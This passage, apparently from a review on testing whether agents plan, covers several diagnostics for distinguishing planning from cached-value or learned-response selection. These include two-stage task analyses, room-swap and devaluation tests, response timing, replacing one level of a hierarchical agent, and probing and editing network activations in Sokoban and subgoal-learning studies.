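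The usual analysis of the game can also misclassify an agent with no special responses. A cached-value agent tends to choose correctly when its stored values for A and B are far apart, and it is then likely to repeat its choice. Correct choices also lead more often to a reward after a common transition, or to no reward after a rare one. The agent therefore repeats its choice most often after the same two kinds of trial as a planner does. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice was correct removed this false sign of planning. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* makes the broader point that changing a task's structure alters the pattern each strategy should produce. An experimenter who changes the game should simulate both kinds of agent before interpreting the results.

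Neural networks can learn such responses too. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free learning method to train a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They then fixed the network's connections and let it play the two-stage game. It responded to rare transitions much as a planner does. Changes in its internal activity let it adapt without further training.

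### Changes the agent has not met

One reply to this objection is to combine changes the agent has met only separately. Suppose an agent has learned to go right when the apple is bad, and also to go right when the rooms are swapped. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, the left corridor leads to the cheese, worth 8, and the right corridor leads to the bad apple and the bread, worth 4. Both learned responses are to go right, but the best choice is left.

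| Selector | Choice in the hall | Earns |
|---|---|---|
| Separate learned responses | right | 4 at most |
| Reactive, with cached values | left | 8 |
| Successor features | right | 4 |
| One skill of lookahead | right | 4 |
| Two skills of lookahead | left | 8 |

A two-skill planner passes this test, and an agent with separate learned responses fails it. A reactive selector with old cached values also passes, but only by luck, so the test is useful only after a single change has ruled that selector out.

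The combined test doesn't separate a one-skill planner from an agent with learned responses, because the planner's old value for room A also leads it to the right. A better test for this pair changes only where skills lead. Six corridors can be connected to six rooms of different worth in 720 ways. The agent could train on 20 of these arrangements and be tested on the other 700. A one-skill planner that knows the new connections will choose correctly every time. An agent that has only stored one response for each of the 20 training arrangements has no basis for choosing in the rest, and might choose correctly no more than one time in six.

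A network may still succeed on the new arrangements by learning a general rule, such as taking whichever corridor leads to the best room. To follow that rule, it has to combine where each corridor leads with the value of the room there, which is the same calculation a one-skill planner makes. Behaviour can then show that the network uses the right information, but showing how it uses that information requires evidence from inside the network.

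Akam and colleagues similarly suggested changing the two-stage game by occasionally reversing where the first actions lead. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment that did this. A reward in state a is no longer enough to show that A is the better action, because A may now lead to b. The agent has to consider both which state is good and where each action currently leads.

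The change makes imitation harder but doesn't rule it out. Two possible good states and two possible sets of connections give only four situations, each with one correct response. With enough training, an agent could learn to recognise all four. Testing on new arrangements is stronger because the agent couldn't have learned the answers beforehand.

### Time to decide

Planning should also take more time or computation than looking up a response. Suppose a selector predicts the results of skills one after another, and each prediction takes 50 milliseconds. With four skills available at every choice, one-skill lookahead takes 200 milliseconds. Two-skill lookahead requires 4 + 16 = 20 predictions, which take one second. With eight skills, the times rise to 400 milliseconds and 3.6 seconds.

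Kool and colleagues note that people respond more slowly when they have more options, especially early in training, and that this fits a model in which people plan at first and later rely on cached values. But finding the highest of eight stored values may also take longer than finding the highest of four, so slower responses alone are weak evidence of planning.

The experimenter can instead vary something only a planner has to consider. If "go left" might end in any of five rooms, a one-skill planner must add up five terms, while a reactive selector still looks up one number. Adding foods to each room should slow a two-skill planner in the hall but not a one-skill planner, which stops at the room's stored value.

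If the agent doesn't slow down when it has more skills to choose from, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent might still be planning. A neural network can evaluate every skill in parallel and take the same time however many there are. Farebrother and colleagues' planner evaluates a set number of candidate sequences, so adding policies to its library need not slow it either.

Response times can also differ for reasons unrelated to the choice of skill. Some researchers have treated slower responses after rare transitions as a sign of planning. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* warns that if each state always requires the same movement, the delay may occur because the subject had prepared the movement for the expected state.

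The timing of the agent's calculations matters as much as their duration. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) in which people first learned that one action was better than another. Later, without choosing between the two actions again, they learned that the better one led to the worse of two states. Many then changed their preference, which looks like planning at the moment of choice.

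A demanding second task reduced this change when people did it while learning about the two states, but not when they did it during the final choice. A short rest before the final choice lessened this reduction. These results suggest that people updated their cached values before the final choice, much as Dyna does, and then chose reactively. *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* raises the same possibility for another decision task, where people could update a choice as soon as they received a reward instead of working it out later.

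Giving people a distracting task while they choose is therefore a useful test of whether they are planning. It is most informative early on, because with long practice, choices that look planned in the two-stage game become resistant to distraction. Akam and colleagues suggest that learned responses have replaced planning by then, while Kool and colleagues suggest that simulated experience has improved the cached values. Either explanation would make the selector reactive when it chooses.

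### Mistakes that point to shallow planning

In the apple test, the one-skill planner makes the distinctive mistake of going left and then taking the bread. Training for reward would not normally teach this, because an agent that had practised with bad apples would learn to go right and get the cheese. An agent that scores 4, 10 and 10 is therefore less likely to be imitating a planner than one with the perfect scores of 8, 12 and 10.

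The evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent that had practised each part separately could make the same mistake as the one-skill planner. For example, if it had met swapped rooms in the hall but bad apples only when it started in room A, it could have learned to respond to each change where it met it. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can check the training record for such experience.

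The experimenter can also predict further mistakes from the stored value that seems to be causing this one. Suppose the planner goes left because its leaf value for room A is still 10. If the experimenter takes it to see room A with the bad apple and lets it correct that value, it should go right on the next trip, even if its stored value for "go left" in the hall has not changed. The same visit should not change what a selector does if it stores only a value for "go left", at least until it walks from the hall again.

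### Planners with the wrong model

The opposite error is to mistake a planner for a reactive selector. A planner that believes "go left" still leads to room A will go left after the swap, just as a reactive selector does. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) argued in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* that researchers had made this mistake about people.

They simulated several planners with no cached values for first-stage choices. One had a built-in false assumption that choosing a certain first-stage symbol would halve the value of the second-stage symbols. Another used a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones. The standard analyses classified both as mixtures of planning and caching.

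The unequal learning rates show how this happens. Suppose each second-stage state has a value of 0.5 and the planner receives a reward of 1. The state's value rises by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 after a common transition and by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 after a rare one. Each first-stage choice leads to its usual state 70% of the time and to the other state 30% of the time, so a change in one state's value changes the difference between the choices' values by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as much. The reward therefore adds 0.16 to the advantage of repeating the choice after a common transition but subtracts only 0.04 after a rare one. With equal learning rates, the two effects would cancel. Here they leave an average of +0.06, which appears in the analysis as caching.

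Feher da Silva and Hare then gave people clearer instructions, with a story that explained why rare transitions occurred. They fitted a model that estimated how much each person relied on planning, from 0 to 1. The median was 0.76 for 21 people who played a version with magic carpets and 0.79 for 24 who played one with spaceships, compared with 0.39 and 0.27 in two earlier studies with more abstract instructions. This is a large difference, although the samples with stories were small. In a later essay with the same title, they reported that the new instructions had eliminated all evidence of learning without a model.

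Some signs of caching remained with the spaceships, but a mistaken model of the task explains them better than caching does. A reward affected the next choice about equally whether the new trial began with the same first-stage display or a different one with the same meaning, and a cached value for one display should not transfer to the other.

Morris and Cushman accept that a wrong model could produce some of their own results. In the extreme case, a planner that believed repeating whatever had just paid off leads to more money would behave exactly like a reactive selector. But they point out that people seem more reactive when they have a second task to do or when less money is at stake. Cached values explain this easily because they take little effort to use, whereas a wrong model is not obviously easier to use than a right one.

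Checking what an agent believes can resolve many of these cases. After the swap, the experimenter can ask where "go left" ends or, if the agent can't answer, measure which room it prepares for. If the agent expects room A, its failure to adapt isn't evidence that the selector is reactive. If it expects room B and still goes left for the apple, it has the right model but isn't using it. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* reports that people can know a task's structure without using it to choose. So an agent must know the task to plan, but that knowledge doesn't show that its selector plans.

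### An order for the tests

The tests work best in an order that settles what the agent knows before drawing conclusions from its choices.

1. **Prepare the agent.** Train it until its choices are stable, and find out where its skills begin and end. Save a copy for each test, and prevent it from replaying experience between a change and the test. People and animals can't be copied, so use a separate group for each test. Repeated changes would themselves teach them how to respond.

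2. **Check its predictions after each change.** The agent should know what has changed and predict the right result for each skill or food concerned. If it doesn't, teach it again away from the choice. Until its predictions are right, a failure to adapt says nothing about whether it plans.

3. **Swap the rooms.** If the agent goes right on its first trip, its selector has used the new destinations, which rules out ordinary cached values and successor features. If it goes left despite correct predictions, it is probably using one of these.

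4. **Make the apple worthless.** Among agents that went right after the swap, one that now goes left and takes the bread is looking one skill ahead, and one that goes right for the cheese is looking at least two ahead. Among those that went left after the swap, one that takes the bad apple is using cached values, and one that goes right is using successor features.

5. **Raise the worth of the dates.** Only an agent that looks two skills ahead should go right and take them. If the result doesn't fit the earlier ones, look for a mixture of strategies or for learning during the tests before naming a type of selector.

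6. **Try new arrangements.** Agents that seem to plan should now face connections between corridors and rooms that they never met in training. Failure despite correct predictions suggests that they passed the earlier tests with learned responses. Success rules out a separate stored response for each familiar arrangement, but not a general rule that a network has learned.

7. **Interfere with the decision.** Vary the number of places where a skill might end, and give people a second task while they choose. If either slows the choice or makes it worse, and neither affects the same choice before the change, the selector is probably working out consequences at that moment. If neither has any effect, the agent may have updated its values in advance or may evaluate all its skills in parallel. With an artificial agent, the next step is to examine or alter the parts that make the choice.

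## Replacing one level and reading plans from internal activations

Artificial agents allow two kinds of test that are difficult or impossible with people and animals. An experimenter can replace one level of the agent and leave the other unchanged. They can also read the agent's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes as it runs, and change them while the agent is choosing.

### Forcing a single skill

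In *OPtions as REsponses*, Vezhnevets, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play rock-paper-scissors on a grid. Two players walk around collecting rocks, papers and scissors until one tags the other, and what each has collected determines the score. A player sees only a small area around itself, so it has to scout to learn what its opponent is collecting. The agent had 16 skills and a selector that gave each skill a weight at every step.

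To find out what each skill did, the researchers overrode the selector and gave one skill all the weight for a whole episode. They ran 100 episodes for each skill against each of three types of opponent, or 4,800 in all. One skill collected scissors, another rock and another paper. Some skills also watched the opponent, and a few largely duplicated each other.

Forcing an agent to use a particular skill can show whether it lost because it chose the wrong skill or because it carried out the skill badly. Suppose an agent efficiently collects rocks but loses to an opponent with paper. If it wins when the experimenter forces it to collect scissors, its skills were good enough and the selector caused the loss.

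The test doesn't show how the selector chooses. In this agent, the selector learned to map what the agent had seen to a set of weights, with no built-in prediction of where a skill would end. Forcing a skill can also produce unrepresentative behavior, because this agent normally blends several skills and can change the blend at any step. A skill that runs alone for a whole episode may meet situations it rarely has to handle by itself.

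### Supplying the plan

An experimenter can also supply the right sequence of steps and measure only how well the agent carries them out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with language models in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Each model received a dictionary that matched five-letter words to numbers. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words were the plan and the dictionary held all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to execute the steps.

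All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had an even chance of having made a mistake within 15 turns. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the required success rate s for the whole task is 0.5, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time can manage about 693. A small improvement within the skills can therefore look like a large improvement in planning.

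The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Larger models did better with a long, correct record, but their accuracy still fell when the record contained errors. Errors in the record did not have this effect on Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer.

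Reasoning also helped when a model received many words at once. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers without reasoning. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best model in the comparison, managed 432.

There was nothing to plan in this task, so a wrong total can't be a planning failure, and the task gives no information about the selector. Sinha and colleagues also note that real tasks may have several correct plans, so a model might depart from the one it was given and still succeed.

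In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) compared supplied plans with plans the agents made themselves. The agents attempted 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. Given subgoals based on experts' annotations, they succeeded only 36.4% of the time with GPT-5-nano, 29.2% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 17.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

GPT-5-nano did only slightly worse when it wrote its own plans in a formal planning language than when it used the human plans, so most of its failures came from carrying out the subgoals. About a third of its actions changed nothing on the page. GPT-5-nano also judged whether each task had succeeded, and the researchers checked only some of its judgements by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

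### What a gap in scores means

If replacing the agent's selector with a correct one raises the score while the skills stay the same, the increase measures how much the agent was losing through poor choices. Any remaining shortfall from a perfect score comes from the skills or from faults outside the agent.

The gap between a planner and a script that supplies the right steps can be zero. *Alpha* (2026) compared the two on a robot arm, with a language model as the planner. The script succeeded in 48 of 75 runs and the language model in 33, but the whole difference came from 15 runs in which the experimenters had corrupted the planner's output. In the other 60 pairs of runs, both succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the rest, so a better selector would not have helped. The language model may still not have been planning, because a reactive selector that had stored the right steps would also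 have matched the script.

A gap can also exaggerate the cost of poor choices. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave language models four ways of organising a task:

- follow a fixed plan;
- revise the plan after each step;
- divide the task into subgoals;
- carry out several plans and keep the best result.

Every method was run on every task, regardless of which one the model would have chosen. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 72% of the time with the method it chose, while 95% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the four methods.

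Bad choices can't account for the whole 23-point difference, because the higher figure gives the agent four attempts at each task. If each method succeeded half the time purely by luck, at least one of the four would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴), even though choosing among them would make no difference. When Oota and colleagues let the best single method try repeatedly, it came within three percentage points of the combined score on all three benchmarks they checked. The model still chose badly, since always dividing the task into subgoals would have solved 84%.

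The experimenter also has to check that the lower level follows the plan. Oota and colleagues gave plans to a general-purpose executor that decides on one step at a time. On ALFWorld, it followed the planned order in 37% to 50% of runs when plans had four or five steps, depending on the model, and in only 5% to 21% when they had six or seven. If the lower level ignores its instructions, a better selector can't improve the score, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the original selector was good.

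### When the levels depend on each other

A selector can adapt to its skills' weaknesses. Suppose the two-room agent has a "go left" skill that always stalls on the way to the apple, worth 10, so its selector has learned to go right for the cheese, worth 8. An experimenter who assumes the apple is the correct choice replaces the selector with one that always goes left.

| | Agent's own skills | Repaired skills |
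|---|---|---|
| Agent's own selector (goes right) | 8 | 8 |
| Replacement selector (goes left) | 0 | 10 |

The replacement selector loses 8 points with the agent's own skills and gains 2 with repaired skills. Neither number alone measures the quality of the original selector, because the best choice depends on what the agent can do. The experimenter should therefore test all four combinations of selector and skills where possible.

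*π0.5* (2025) describes a robot model that chooses its own subtasks, such as picking up a pillow, while cleaning a home. The researchers kept its low-level control the same and varied who or what chose the subtasks. They expected a human expert to choose best, but the robot did better with its own choices. It may have been better at carrying out instructions like the ones it had learned to give itself. The robot did worst with subtasks chosen by GPT-4, which had no training on robot data.

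The second-best version ran without a separate selector, although its training had included examples of subtasks. Its lower level had apparently learned much of what the selector did. Removing a selector therefore doesn't always remove the ability to choose what to do next, and a small drop in score doesn't show that choosing was unimportant.

### Giving the skills to a known planner

The experimenter can also give the agent's skills to a program known to plan. If that program succeeds where the agent's own selector fails, the skills were good enough for the task. Farebrother and colleagues built such a planner, and it performed better than the policies did alone. If it had failed, the cause might have been the skills or the planner's predictions of where they lead.

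A less drastic test keeps the selector and changes how much it computes. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) used several Gemini 2.5 models as selectors for robots. Letting a model reason before it chose improved performance on every type of task, with the largest gains on long tasks. This is consistent with the selector working out the consequences of its choices, but the extra reasoning may instead have helped it interpret what it saw.

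In *τ0-VLA* (2026), the upper level can either use the first subtask it generates or compute further with a world model. Comparing the two settings after a change such as swapping the rooms would show what the extra computation adds, because the lower level stays the same.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

Replacement tests show how much a level contributes, but not how it makes its choices. To study that, Bush and colleagues looked inside their Sokoban-playing network for evidence of all three conditions in their definition of planning: forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences, and acting on them.

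To find plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations. For each square of the 8 × 8 board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". These probes were much more accurate than similar ones given only the board, so the network had computed the information itself.

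The answers for all the squares together formed routes, such as a line of arrows from a box to a target. The routes changed as the network computed, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In several examples, the network dropped a route that would not work and formed another. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans relies largely on such examples, so it is less direct than the rest of the evidence.

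To test whether the plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the activations so that the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route pointed along that route. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box had two routes. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using random probes.

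| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes worked much better than the random ones in every case, which is strong evidence that the network acts on these plans. The comparison is necessary because the random probes also redirected the agent about 30% of the time, and their results varied greatly from one probe to another.

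The plans consist of single moves and pushes. A box's route may cover many steps, but the study did not identify skills with their own stopping rules or a selector that chooses among them. Changing a route changes both where the agent is going and which primitive actions it takes. The experiment therefore shows that the network plans, but can't separate planning at one level of a hierarchy from planning at the other.

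### Finding skills inside a network

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) did find something like separate skills. They trained networks to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. One version of the task used a small grid, and the other used a simulated four-legged robot with eight joints. The training data did not include the experts' subgoals.

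Linear probes could partly recover the current subgoal in the grid. Their accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% near the middle of the network, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible subgoals. The probes assigned higher probability to the right subgoal as the expert's movements gave more evidence of it, so part of the error reflects how little evidence there is when a subgoal begins.

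The researchers then trained one controller for each subgoal. A controller is a small addition to the network that changes its activations and leaves the network itself as it was:

new activations = old activations + U × old activations

Here U is a table of numbers learned for that subgoal. While a controller was active, the network produced all the movements needed to reach the subgoal. Switching controllers in the right order let the network solve tasks with longer sequences of subgoals, in orders that had not appeared in its training.

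This is good evidence of reusable skills, but not of a selector that plans, because the researchers supplied the order. The experiment was in effect a replacement test with a perfect selector. The probes aren't evidence of a planning selector either, because they identify the subgoal an expert is currently pursuing, whereas a planning selector needs to predict the result of a skill before it starts.

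A later version learned its controllers without labels for the subgoals. The controllers' codes gave only limited control over the robot. Activating the code for "go to blue" partway through a run raised success at reaching blue from 23% to 36%. For a pair of locations that had never followed each other in training, activating the code for the second location raised success from 10% to 24%.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a selector to choose among these codes. It learned from a single reward at the end of each successful run and eventually solved tasks on which ordinary training of the network failed. The selector mapped activations to a code, so its design didn't require it to compare predicted results. It might have learned to do so anyway, as the Sokoban network did, but success at the task it trained on can't show whether the selector did.

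### Changing where a skill is expected to end

Neither study changed the predicted end of a skill the agent had not yet started. Doing so would directly test whether the selector uses a skill model. In the two-room example, the experiment could run as follows.

1. **Train the probes.** Connect the corridors to the rooms in varied ways, and tell the agent the connections each time. While it is still in the hall, train one probe to read where "go left" would end and another to do the same for "go right". Include trips on which the agent then chooses the other skill. Otherwise a probe may simply detect which room the agent intends to visit. Test the probes on arrangements that they have not met.

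2. **Change the predictions.** Put the agent in the hall with "go left" leading to room A and "go right" to room B. Before it chooses, alter its activations so that the probes give the opposite answer. Make the change about as large as the natural difference between the two arrangements, and use random changes of the same size as a comparison.

3. **Restore the activations.** Remove the change as soon as the agent has chosen. In some systems, such as HWM, the predicted end state also becomes the running skill's target, so a change that remained in place would alter the movements too.

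4. **Check each skill separately.** Repeat the change, force the agent to run each skill in turn, and compare its movements with normal runs. This covers skills that it no longer chooses.

A planner should now go right, because it predicts that the apple room is on that side. But a change that merely pushed the agent towards "go right" would have the same effect. To rule this out, the experimenter can let the apple go bad and take the agent to see room A, so it learns the room is now worth only 4. The same change to the predictions should then send a planner left, towards the cheese.

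| Selector | Good apple: normal choice | Good apple: predictions changed | Bad apple: normal choice | Bad apple: predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two skills of lookahead | left | right | right | left |
| Reactive, with cached values | left | left | left | left |
| Successor features | left | left | right | right |

A reactive selector should make the same choice with or without the change, even if the probes work perfectly, because the network may predict where a skill ends for some purpose other than choosing a skill. For example, when Xiang and Liu replaced HWM's upper-level search with a small network, the predictions served only to give the lower level a target. Leaving a false prediction in place in that version should change the movements but not the choice, which makes it a useful negative control. The original HWM, which searches before it chooses, and the planner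 built by Farebrother and colleagues could serve as positive controls.

If both the choice and the movements change even after the experimenter has restored the activations, the intervention was probably too broad to test one level alone. The row for successor features also holds only if the change affects just the predicted room. If it also alters the stored prediction of which food follows each skill, that selector will change its choice too. The room swap can reveal the mistake, since an agent that goes the wrong way after a real swap isn't using up-to-date destinations.

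The same method can measure lookahead depth. While the agent is still in the hall, the experimenter would change the predicted result of a second skill, for example by making the network expect the skill that takes the apple to produce bread. A selector that looks two skills ahead should then go right for the cheese, while one that looks only one skill ahead should still go left because it relies on its stored value for the room.

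### When a probe finds nothing

The selector may be planning even if a probe finds no predicted end state. A linear probe can detect only information that can be read from a weighted sum of activations, and the network may encode its predictions nonlinearly. It may also compute a prediction only briefly, or write it down as text. Some planners have no skill model because they simulate each primitive step instead.

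The probe may also be in the wrong place. In the grid task of Kobayashi and colleagues, the early layers showed little sign of subgoals, and probes near the output became less accurate after the network had trained for a long time. A layer where subgoals can be read may still be a poor place to change them. Subgoals remained readable from the middle of the network to its end, but controllers worked best in the middle. In Sokoban, attempts to change a box's route succeeded 56% of the time in the first layer and 81% in the third.

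The experimenter should try several layers, moments and kinds of probe, and show that the same procedure finds end states in a similar agent known to plan, before treating a failure to find them as evidence against planning.
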